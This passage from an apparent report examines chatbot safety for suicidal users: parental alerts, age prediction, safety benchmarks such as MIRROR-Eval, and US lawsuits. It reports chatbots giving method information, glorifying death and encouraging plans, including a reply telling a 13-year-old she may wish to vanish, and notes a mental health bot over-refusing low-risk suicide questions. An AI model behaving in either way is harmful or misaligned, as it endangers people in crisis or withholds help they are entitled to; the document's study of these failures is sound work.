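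The parent learns what kind of concern it is but doesn't see the conversation. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that the alerts "are not real-time monitoring" and may miss some concerns. The alerts now also cover signs of disordered eating, though not in ChatGPT's coding and work tools. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop.

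Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a brief notification. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.

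Telling users first is a good design. It lets them ring their friend themselves, and it avoids the kind of misunderstanding alleged by Joshua Enneking's family, who say he believed somebody was watching. But the feature can't help users who have nobody to nominate, and that includes many of the young people who confide in chatbots. An hour may also be too long in an acute crisis.

Two groups have tested whether the parental alerts arrive. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that one of those testers posed as a 13-year-old and wrote for half an hour, at one point saying she needed to make a plan and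 stick to it. Other conversations lasted an hour.

The Institute's wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. Two came from a set of 450 prompts covered in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource. These figures don't show that 249 alerts were missed, because one alert can cover a whole conversation and a teenager can need a helpline number without being in enough danger for a call to her parents, though the half-hour about making a plan is much harder to excuse.

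OpenAI disputed the findings. It told Tech Times UK that much of the testing took place before the family controls had fully launched, and that linking two accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity. It said it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once the accounts are linked. The identity checks are reasonable, since connecting a child to the wrong adult could be dangerous. But the Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. OpenAI also disclosed the linking delay only after the tests, so parents would not have known about it either.

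A week later the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran a test that avoided this problem. Brinsa describes the set-up in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The group created four accounts for 13-year-olds, in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland, linked each one to a parent's account, and waited at least a day. From 13 to 16 October it entered the same 30 questions in each account, a third of them about suicide and self-harm, and started a new conversation for every question.

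The British and Irish parents each got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish parent later got a second. The American and Canadian parents got no alert, although the researchers checked for at least five days after the test. None of the four parents was alerted to the questions about eating disorders.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the group's conclusion that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. This fits the "two of four" result if the group was counting conversations rather than families. Counting families seems fairer, because a parent who has had one warning knows to check on the child.

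Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate. If every account had the same chance of producing an alert, two alerts out of four would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The linking delay can't explain the missing alerts, because the accounts had been linked for a day. The two alerts that did arrive count against the Institute's suggestion that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history, at least as a fixed rule, because these accounts had almost none. OpenAI may have changed the system between the two tests, or the reviewers may have judged similar conversations differently. Outsiders can't tell which, because they never see which conversations reached a reviewer.

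Both groups campaign for stronger protection of children and designed their tests to be hard, so neither result shows how often the system fails in ordinary families. OpenAI told reporters that the Center's method isn't applied consistently across AI products. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing how many conversations its classifier flags, how many alerts its reviewers send, and how long they take.

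A complete test would also count how often a system intervenes unnecessarily. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) designed one in which trained people write to ChatGPT from a child's account while someone monitors the linked parent's inbox. They measure how often the parent gets a notification, how often harmful content gets through, and how often the product blocks harmless requests. A system could do well on the first two measures by blocking everything and sending a parent ten alerts a day, but most parents would soon ignore the alerts.

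Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, the Institute's parent organisation, called the controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's launch announcement, but a year later he was among their sharpest critics. The idea behind the alerts is still sound, and the 15-minute warnings in Britain and Ireland show that OpenAI can deliver them quickly. However, a child may still be at risk when the family receives no alert.

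### Working out who is a child

Protections for teenagers depend on knowing which users are teenagers, and children often give a false date of birth. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate users' ages. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists signals that include the age of the account, the times of day it is used, how that use changes over time, and the age the user gave. When the company isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the teenage version. An adult given that version by mistake can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company.

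This is another base-rate decision, but the errors are less serious. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version loses some content and a few minutes, while a child wrongly placed in the adult version loses the protections altogether, so it makes sense to accept many wrong guesses about adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults got stuck in the teenage version and resented having to give more personal details to get out. If 900 million adults used ChatGPT and the model misplaced 2% of them, 18 million people would have to choose between giving those details and staying in the teenage version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days and that OpenAI never receives it.

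Despite this cautious policy, the Institute's testers couldn't get the system to recognise a child. Fowler reports that over a week they used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts with references to puberty, school lockers and homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot mentioned that age in its answer.

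A week may be too short for a model that relies on patterns of use over time, and a company shouldn't reclassify an account because of one joke about being 13. But if a user repeatedly claims to be 13, the product could immediately apply the teenage protections to that conversation without requiring a selfie, then decide about the account later.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, and it limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. They could still make stories and videos. If the company correctly identifies a user as a minor, the ban removes the risk of a long, intimate and badly handled conversation on that app, whereas any classifier could miss some of these conversations.

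Like ChatGPT's teenage version, the ban misses any child whom the app mistakes for an adult. It also does nothing for adults, and it could hurt the children it removes, as Nina's case suggests. Gradually shortening the daily limit was better than locking everyone out overnight, but a month is not long to replace a confidant. The company should have offered those users a person to talk to. It is unknown whether they found one or moved to another chatbot.

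In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from an American technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes both bans for minors and age checks for everyone. The report proposes that parents mark a phone or computer as a child's when they set it up, and that the device send this signal to every app. Adults wouldn't have to submit selfies to prove their age, and the signal would work for small apps that can't build an age-prediction model. It wouldn't cover children who use a parent's old phone or whose parents never turn the setting on, and those may be the children with the least supervision. For companion apps, where the recorded failures are worst, allowing only users whom the device or an age check identifies as adults seems safer than waiting for parents to act.

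### Reminders and time limits

Parents can set quiet hours when a teenager with a linked account can't open ChatGPT. The app may also suggest a break after long use, and the teenage version may remind users that they are talking to an AI tool. Ambrose supports time limits that parents choose but argues against regulators setting them.

Such limits could help, because safeguards can weaken in long conversations and heavy use can replace time with other people. But a model can drift even in a short conversation if it is emotional, so a deployer worried about drift might do more good by starting a fresh context, with a short summary of any known risk, than by sending the user away.

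A timer that ignores risk can also do harm. A boy who has just written that he wants to die should not see a locked screen telling him to come back at seven in the morning. The screen could show a crisis line, and the product could send the conversation to a reviewer before it closes. Reminders that the bot is not human have the same weakness as Character.AI's disclaimer.

### Privacy, police and the risk of silence

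Every safeguard that acts on a disclosure gives users a small reason not to disclose. Many young people who confide in a chatbot have told nobody else. If some of them stop confiding because they expect a call to their parents, the product loses its only chance to respond.

Suppose, using the same invented figures, that the stricter threshold triggers alerts, and fear of them leads 10% of the 1,500 people with a plan to say nothing. The classifier then catches 70% of the remaining 1,350, or 945 people instead of 1,050, and the 150 who said nothing no longer get even a helpline number. Whether alerts are worthwhile depends on how much they help and how many people keep quiet because of them, and we don't have good estimates of either. I would tentatively favour alerts to a person the user has chosen, since choosing someone in advance removes much of the surprise.

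Alerting parents is a harder case because teenagers don't choose their parents. A parent is the best person to tell for most children, but an alert could further endanger a child whose distress comes from violence at home or from hiding something the parents would punish. Leaving out the transcript and having a human review the alert both help, but a reviewer who sees only the chat may not know what the parent is like. Telling the teenager before the alert goes out, as Trusted Contact does for adults, would at least let her name a different adult.

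Contacting the police carries the greatest risk. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Sam Altman had said that notifying the authorities in such cases "may be reasonable", according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*. OpenAI now leaves the emergency call to the parent, according to its current help page.

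An ambulance can save someone who has already begun an attempt. But in some places the people who arrive are armed officers with little training in mental health, and a frightened person may react badly to them. The company may also have no reliable address for the user. Calling emergency services therefore seems justified only when a human reviewer believes that an attempt is under way or about to begin, and nobody closer can get there. A deployer that adopts this policy should state it where users will see it, so they know that help might come but isn't guaranteed.

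Detection also requires companies to keep and read some very private messages, which can outlast the company that collected them. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Brinsa reports that one bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the app, its user accounts and their chat histories, on condition that a court allows the transfer of the chats without new consent from users. A teenager who confided in a character two years ago could not have expected that those chats might be sold. Companies can reduce the danger by storing risk scores instead of full transcripts where possible, and by deleting flagged conversations once a case is closed, unless the law requires them to keep the records.

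### What a small deployer could add

A seven-person company can build a useful part of OpenAI's system, though not all of it. A hypothetical companion app might have 10,000 weekly users who send 500,000 messages a day. A free moderation service could check those messages. The company could instead run an open-weight classifier through a hosting firm. If each check covered 500 tokens (word fragments) at 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $25 a day, or about $9,000 a year.

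The company then has to decide what the app does when a message is flagged. The app could replace any reply that scores high for self-harm instructions or encouragement. When a user's message suggests intent, it could suspend the persona, ask directly about safety and show a crisis line. A programmer could build this in a few weeks. The company could link to Find a Helpline, the international directory that OpenAI's help page uses, instead of maintaining its own list of numbers for every country.

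Human review is practical at this size too. If the app's users had the same rate of planning as in the base-rate example, and each had one conversation a week, the looser threshold would flag about 113 conversations a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take a little over nine hours. That review is enough to find and fix bad replies, but one part-time reviewer can't respond at all hours, so the company should not promise to alert anyone. It should tell users clearly that nobody is monitoring their chats live.

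The larger expense is expert help. A clinician needs to write the crisis messages, choose examples for setting the thresholds and advise reviewers on difficult cases. A few days of that work would cost a small company several thousand dollars and would probably do more good than a more elaborate classifier. A company that can't afford it could limit its app to adults and avoid characters that present themselves as therapists or devoted partners.

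Someone should check each month that any safeguard a deployer builds still works, by sending a few agreed test messages from an ordinary account in every country where the app is available. The Center for Countering Digital Harm tested only four pairs of accounts and found that two parents would not have been notified.

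## How well chatbots do when tested

A deployer can check whether its safeguards are still working by sending the chatbot a few messages each month. Measuring how well a chatbot responds to people in crisis, or comparing it with other chatbots, requires hundreds of conversations under the same conditions.

### How researchers build a test

Researchers can't ethically send suicidal people to chatbots that might harm them, so in most tests a language model plays the user. The researchers give this model a profile and limit the number of turns. A clinician or another model then scores the transcript against a rubric that describes good and bad behaviour.

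*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind from Spring Health, an American mental health company. The test has 100 invented users, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and 10 at no risk, included to catch false alarms. A model plays each user in two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the model wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the team told it to write more like the person in the profile and to end the conversation if the chatbot stopped being useful.

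A second model then answers up to 35 questions about each transcript, most of them yes or no, starting with those about the most serious failures. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. A developer can see which answer led to a bad rating and fix that problem. Testing one chatbot costs about $220, which even a small deployer could afford.

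The test runs through the API, so it doesn't account for helpline banners or human reviewers. Its user profiles are also public, so a developer could train a model to do well with those particular users.

### MIRROR-Eval

The Singapore study by Liao and colleagues, published in October 2026, tested finished products through their public apps. Its test, MIRROR-Eval, has six simulated users: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Their backgrounds draw on research into suicides in Singapore, and they write as Singaporeans do, sometimes in Singlish.

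Each of the six users had one version with suicidal ideation and another with a plan. The researchers tested eight chatbots from six products: three Character.AI characters, Replika and four general assistants. They kept ten conversations of 20 turns for every combination of user, version and chatbot, for a total of 960.

Google's Gemma played the users, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the transcripts. It checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as giving method information, glorifying death or taking the place of professional care, and seven protective ones. One reply could contain several harmful behaviours. The main measure is the share of conversations with at least five.

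The two right-hand columns below add up the average counts for each type of behaviour, rounded to whole numbers.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Harmful behaviours per conversation, ideation | Harmful behaviours per conversation, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "therapist" | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI "bully" | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI "best friend" | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
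| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 2 | 2 |

Crisis referrals differed even more. When users had ideation, 5.4% of conversations with the companion apps contained a referral, compared with 82.9% of those with general assistants. When users had a plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%.

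But a referral did not make the rest of a conversation safe. In one case Grok gave the 13-year-old two crisis lines and, in the same reply, told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish.

Among the general assistants, the share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23.3% at the ideation stage to 10.0% at the planning stage for GPT-5.5 and from about 43% to 28% for Gemini, but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. Liao and colleagues describe the companion apps as near the maximum at both stages. That is misleading for Replika, because the published ranges imply that its share rose from about 58% to 95%.

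The kind of harm changed too. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion apps, the app gave information about methods, glorified death or encouraged the user to go further with the plan. It did all three in about a third of those 170.

The 26-year-old woman did not fit the pattern. With her, the companion apps averaged 14.2 harmful behaviours at ideation and 8.9 at planning. Six invented users are too few to show whether she is unusual or represents a large group of real users.

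### How much MIRROR-Eval proves

An OpenAI model judged every transcript, including those from OpenAI's own GPT-5.5. If it favoured its maker, GPT-5.5's score would be too good. But Claude, a competitor's model, scored slightly better, so simple favouritism can't explain the ranking. The difference between the two (12 of 120 conversations for Claude and 20 for GPT-5.5) could easily be chance. The gap between either of them and Character.AI is far too large to be chance.

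Nobody measured how accurately GPT-5.4 applied the rubric, which is a more serious problem. The six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, not its decisions on transcripts. They also disagreed about "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps at the planning stage. The main finding holds without that behaviour, since the published counts still give an average of about 13.4 harmful behaviours per planning conversation for the companion apps and about 3.9 for the general assistants.

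The simulated users may have inflated the counts. Gemma writes each user message in response to the chatbot's last reply, so if the chatbot approves of a plan, the simulated user may elaborate on it, which gives the chatbot more to approve of. Real conversations can escalate in the same way. But when one conversation contains twenty harmful behaviours, some may follow from a single bad reply near the start, so they are not independent mistakes. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also detect harm more easily when a user is explicit. This could explain part of the rise at the planning stage.

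Their conclusion that in general assistants "recognition and safer responding moved together" is wrong, or at least much too strong. The correlation they report between recognising the crisis and harmful behaviour is only −0.165, where −1 would mean that better recognition always came with less harm. Differences in recognition therefore account for roughly 3% of the differences in harm (0.165 squared is 0.027). Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still passed the five-behaviour threshold in 82.5%. The link might be stronger in a more varied set of assistants, because these four recognised the risk 92.7% of the time, which left little variation to study. On this evidence, though, a deployer shouldn't treat a good risk-detection score as a sign that its chatbot replies safely.

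The results also apply only to the products as they were between May and July 2026. The two best-scoring assistants have since had successors, and Character.AI and Replika can change their models without announcing it. Newer models may do better, but the declined-referral study is a reason not to assume so.

### Whether a model can stand in for a clinician

The best check on model judges comes from Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They used an earlier version of VERA-MH, with ten invented users, to generate 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

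α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77, and GPT-4o's alpha with their majority view was 0.81 when it acted as judge. Three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. By this measure, a model is about as good a judge as another clinician from the same company.

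That is a strong result on average, but the model judges still made some serious errors. They agreed with the clinicians in only 77.4% to 84.9% of the cases where most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, and missed the rest. The GPT-4o judge's agreement with the clinicians also varied by chatbot, from 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o to 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. Such differences could distort a ranking of chatbots, although 30 conversations per chatbot is a small sample.

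The clinicians are also an imperfect standard. They disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, most often between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. All of them worked for Spring Health and had trained on the same form, so outside clinicians might agree less.

The chatbots' ratings were poor. Clinicians gave the best rating 30.7% of the time and the worst 23.9%. According to the model judge, the chatbot failed in half of the conversations to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger, which is far from good practice. These were older models, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 seem better at asking about these risks.

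In *AICompanionBench*, Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) had 20 models classify 2,123 real Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The models could be effective at detecting explicit harm but were weaker when it was only implied. People tend to post their most striking conversations, so subtle harm is probably more common in Replika conversations overall than in this sample. Tests are therefore most likely to undercount subtle failures, such as a bot gradually becoming someone's only confidant.

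### Whether a model can stand in for a person in crisis

Bentley and colleagues also asked the clinicians how realistic the simulated users were. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median rating was 4 for how the users presented their problems and 3 for how they wrote. The clinicians' main complaint was that the users repeated themselves, and the team has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already written.

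The larger weakness is in how the users disclosed suicidal thoughts. The researchers told some to hide them and others to be open, but the clinicians' ratings matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. Users who only hint are the hardest for a chatbot to help, so researchers need to be sure that the users told to hide their thoughts did so. None of the ten users was under 18, although many of the recorded cases involve minors.

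It's also unclear what "realistic" should mean here. Clinicians know how patients talk in an office, but people often write to a chatbot more bluntly than they would talk to a therapist. Belli and colleagues make this point about their own test. They also warn that a model may play a stereotype of a group instead of a person, so they left race out of the profiles.

More realistic simulated patients are possible. *SimAI* (2026) describes patients built on a network that links events, thoughts, feelings, physical sensations and behaviour, and each turn of the conversation activates a different part of it. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and, on average, rated them more authentic than the alternatives. This is encouraging, but it is easier to seem real to a trainee for one interview than to behave as a desperate person would over four months.

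### Tests that use single messages

An older and cheaper approach is to send the chatbot one message and score the reply. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) sent each of 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets to five models, three times. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis or no crisis, and scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

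Harmful replies were rare overall. Grok 4 Fast had the highest rate, 2.79%, followed by Llama 4 Scout at 0.80%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4o mini were both close to 0.5%, and GPT-5 nano had the lowest rate, 0.26%. These rates understate how often the models gave harmful replies to people in crisis, because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. Among the messages that did, Grok's rate works out at about 6.4%. For messages about self-harm without suicidal intent, its rate was 17.5%, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 nano. All five models gave harmful replies more often to messages about self-harm than to messages about suicidal ideation.

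GPT-4o mini, the judge in this study, was somewhat less reliable than a person. Its scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84.2% of the time, while the two humans were that close to each other 95.3% of the time. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, since it gave them the lowest average score of the five.

Single-message tests can miss failures that come later in a conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tested ten models made for role-play, identified the first unsafe reply in each seven-turn conversation that went wrong. It was the chatbot's first reply in 16.42% of these conversations and came after the third turn in 43.56%. A test that stopped at one reply would have passed about five in six of them. Even 20 or 30 turns may be too few, since Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months.

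Single questions are still useful for testing many products. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put 5,000 questions to characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, Talkie and Chub AI. On each platform, they divided the questions among 100 popular characters, then divided the same questions among 100 others. The characters gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The unsafe rate ranged from just under 39% on LoveScape to about 80% on Joyland.

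Popular characters were less safe than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safeguards may make a character less appealing, which would give platforms a reason not to use them. That is plausible, but popular characters may instead be less safe because more of them are villains and lovers. Chai's own experiment, in which a filter increased retention, is better evidence about what users will accept.

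This study is only indirect evidence about suicide. Its 16 categories include fraud, defamation and false beliefs, and none is specifically about self-harm. Some unsafe answers may have been harmless fiction, as the researchers point out. But the gap was wide even in categories such as misinformation, where general assistants were almost always safe and false information adds little to a character.

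### Tests by clinicians and child-safety groups

Human testers can follow up on a worrying reply, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. The charity Common Sense Media worked with experts from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation to assess Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps for *AI Companions Decoded* (2025). It concluded in April 2025 that the apps posed unacceptable risks to anyone under 18. Adult researchers for ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, later spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's bots. This kind of testing is good for finding types of failure that a rubric has missed, but it gives a poor estimate of how often failures happen because testers choose where to take each conversation.

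*CAREBench* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts to test child safety more broadly, including grooming and emotional dependence. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30% of the prompts, and GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also judged every conversation in MIRROR-Eval. Its poor result here doesn't invalidate those judgements, because judging a reply is a different task from writing one, but it is another reason to want a second judge from a different company.

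### Where the results agree

The most consistent result across the tests is a large gap between entertainment bots and the better general assistants. MIRROR-Eval and the study of character platforms both found it, though they used different users, questions and judges. The studies' rates can look further apart than they are because each study counts differently. For example, Juneja and Lomidze judged 35.7% of Character.AI's replies harmful, while MIRROR-Eval's figure was 85.0% to 92.5% of conversations. At Juneja and Lomidze's rate, a 20-reply conversation would contain about seven harmful replies.

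General assistants can also do badly, however. Grok had the highest rate of harmful replies in *Between Help and Harm* and did about as badly as the companion apps in MIRROR-Eval, though it was level with Gemini and Kimi in *CAREBench*. Each test used a different version of Grok, so the poor results are probably not limited to one release.

A chatbot's safety score can depend as much on the test as on the model, so a developer could truthfully advertise near-perfect scores and leave out worse ones. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated four published tests with six general-purpose models and Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests. On a third, which covers self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, the general-purpose models gave potentially harmful answers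 18.0% to 52.0% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Ash.

Ash's caution also made it less useful. It directly answered only about 5% of the suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. Someone who asks Ash an ordinary question about suicide for a school essay, or because a friend has died, would rarely get a direct answer.

### Whether scores predict what happens to people

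No published study has shown that people are safer with a chatbot that scores well on one of these tests. Bentley and colleagues say they don't know whether their results carry over to real conversations or to what happens to users afterwards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a trial test for American teenagers that weights each model's failures by how many teenagers are likely to encounter them. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but the researchers say their figure doesn't estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed.

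Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash. An AI model flagged 800 of them for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's safety classifier had caught 456 of these, and clinicians who read the other 344 confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had still given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The three conversations in which it hadn't all involved self-injury, which was also the area where chatbots did worst in *Between Help and Harm*.

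The researchers then had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. When a sample of n contains no failures, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, so the team put the failure rate at no more than 0.50% of conversations. That figure is correct but easy to misread, because the other 594 conversations contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. For users at risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

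Real conversations also included cases that test designers might not have thought of. One user made up a private code for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and when the user later wrote only in that code, Ash's classifier did not flag the messages.

Even this study measured whether users received crisis resources, not whether they were safe the next day. In one of the three conversations it counts as failures, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning a helpline, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. That is one person's account on one day, but a rubric that only checks for a phone number would score a chatbot higher for giving the number without relieving the urge. Slingshot could find out which matters more by asking consenting users how they are a week later and comparing their answers with the scores.

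## What courts and laws require

American laws on companion chatbots don't set a minimum score on tests like these. Most of the legal pressure on deployers has come from lawsuits by families and state officials under much older laws on defective products, careless conduct and misleading advertising.

### What a family has to prove

A wrongful death claim lets close relatives seek compensation for a death that someone else wrongfully caused, so a family suing a chatbot company has to identify what the company did wrong. Most of these suits allege defective design, failure to warn or negligence, and often all three.

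A design is defective if the product is dangerous even when it works as the company built it. In California, a plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The dispute is often over whether the company could have used a safer design. Chai's finding that a filter raised retention would help a plaintiff because it weakens the claim that safeguards ruin the product.

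Failure to warn means a company knew, or should have known, about a danger and didn't tell users. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A family whose child died before then can ask when the company found out. Character.AI's notice that everything its characters said was made up is a warning about accuracy, so it's a weak defense against a claim about emotional dependence.

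Negligence means that the company failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Take the hypothetical companion app with 10,000 weekly users, which could run a self-harm classifier for about $9,000 a year. If L is $10 million, close to the value American agencies put on preventing one death, the classifier is worth its cost if it prevents one death in about 1,100 years. Adding a clinician's fees and the nuisance of false alarms might raise B to $100,000 a year, and one death prevented in a century would still justify it. Jurors don't do this sum, but it shows how weak "we were too small to afford it" would sound to them.

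A strict product liability claim can be easier to win than a negligence claim, because the family has to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. Much of the litigation is therefore about whether a chatbot is a product.

### The companies' defences

**Protected speech.** The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the courts' power to punish speech, and companies argue that it covers chatbots' replies. Courts have ruled both ways in older cases about speech and suicide. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit by parents who blamed a rock song for their son's suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her suicidal boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence.

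A chatbot's reply resembles the girlfriend's messages more than the song, because it addresses one person who may just have disclosed a plan. But nobody at the company wrote it or meant it to kill anyone, and intent usually matters when courts decide which dangerous speech to punish. The same dispute has come up in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff argues the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.

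Families can avoid part of the problem by suing over how the company built the app, for example by claiming that it should have checked ages or alerted a parent. A claim that a character should never have told a boy to "come home" is much harder to separate from the character's words.

**Immunity for users' content.** Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post, such as comments on a forum. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the replies. A companion app's maker could still try to claim this protection when a user wrote the character, but a user who describes a jealous lover in two sentences hasn't written the thousands of lines the model then generates.

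OpenAI argued misuse in its defence, saying that Adam Raine broke its terms by discussing suicide. In product cases, misuse is usually a good defence only if the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it would struggle to call this use unforeseeable. A jury might still reduce the damages if it found the user partly at fault.

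In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is weaker when users tell the chatbot what they are considering. Mathias Habib's family, for example, alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself.

**Causation.** Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so they did not hold others legally responsible for the death, even if earlier wrongdoing had contributed to it. They have made exceptions where the defendant was responsible for the person's care or could foresee the suicide. A family has to show that the bot more likely than not caused the death, which is a lower standard than scientists would use. Even so, the companies' best defence on the facts is that no one can be sure what would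 have happened without the bot. That defence will be weaker when the claim rests on specific advice, such as telling Adam Raine not to leave evidence for his family, than when it rests on months of gloomy conversation.

Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

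### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death produced the first major ruling on these questions. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of it. She allowed the product claims about the app's design, such as missing age checks, but not those about ideas or expression in the conversations. She also let claims against Google continue, and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

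Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, leaving the question open. She accepted that the company could argue on behalf of its users' right to receive speech. AI CERTs, which sells professional certificates, makes the order sound more final than it was by describing it as rejecting First Amendment immunity for design claims. Character.AI hadn't asked Conway to dismiss the case under Section 230, so the order offers little guidance on that defence either.

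At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell Setzer's death. Other courts don't have to follow her order, but they can adopt its reasoning.

No appeals court will now review it. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and four related suits by families, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. In July, MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reported that the parties in the Colorado suits had signed agreements and were waiting for judges to approve settlements involving minors.

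Settling spares a bereaved family years of litigation and having to hear a company's lawyers blame their child. But a confidential settlement sets no legal rule for other deployers to follow, and they can't learn what safeguards, if any, the company promised to add.

### The cases against OpenAI

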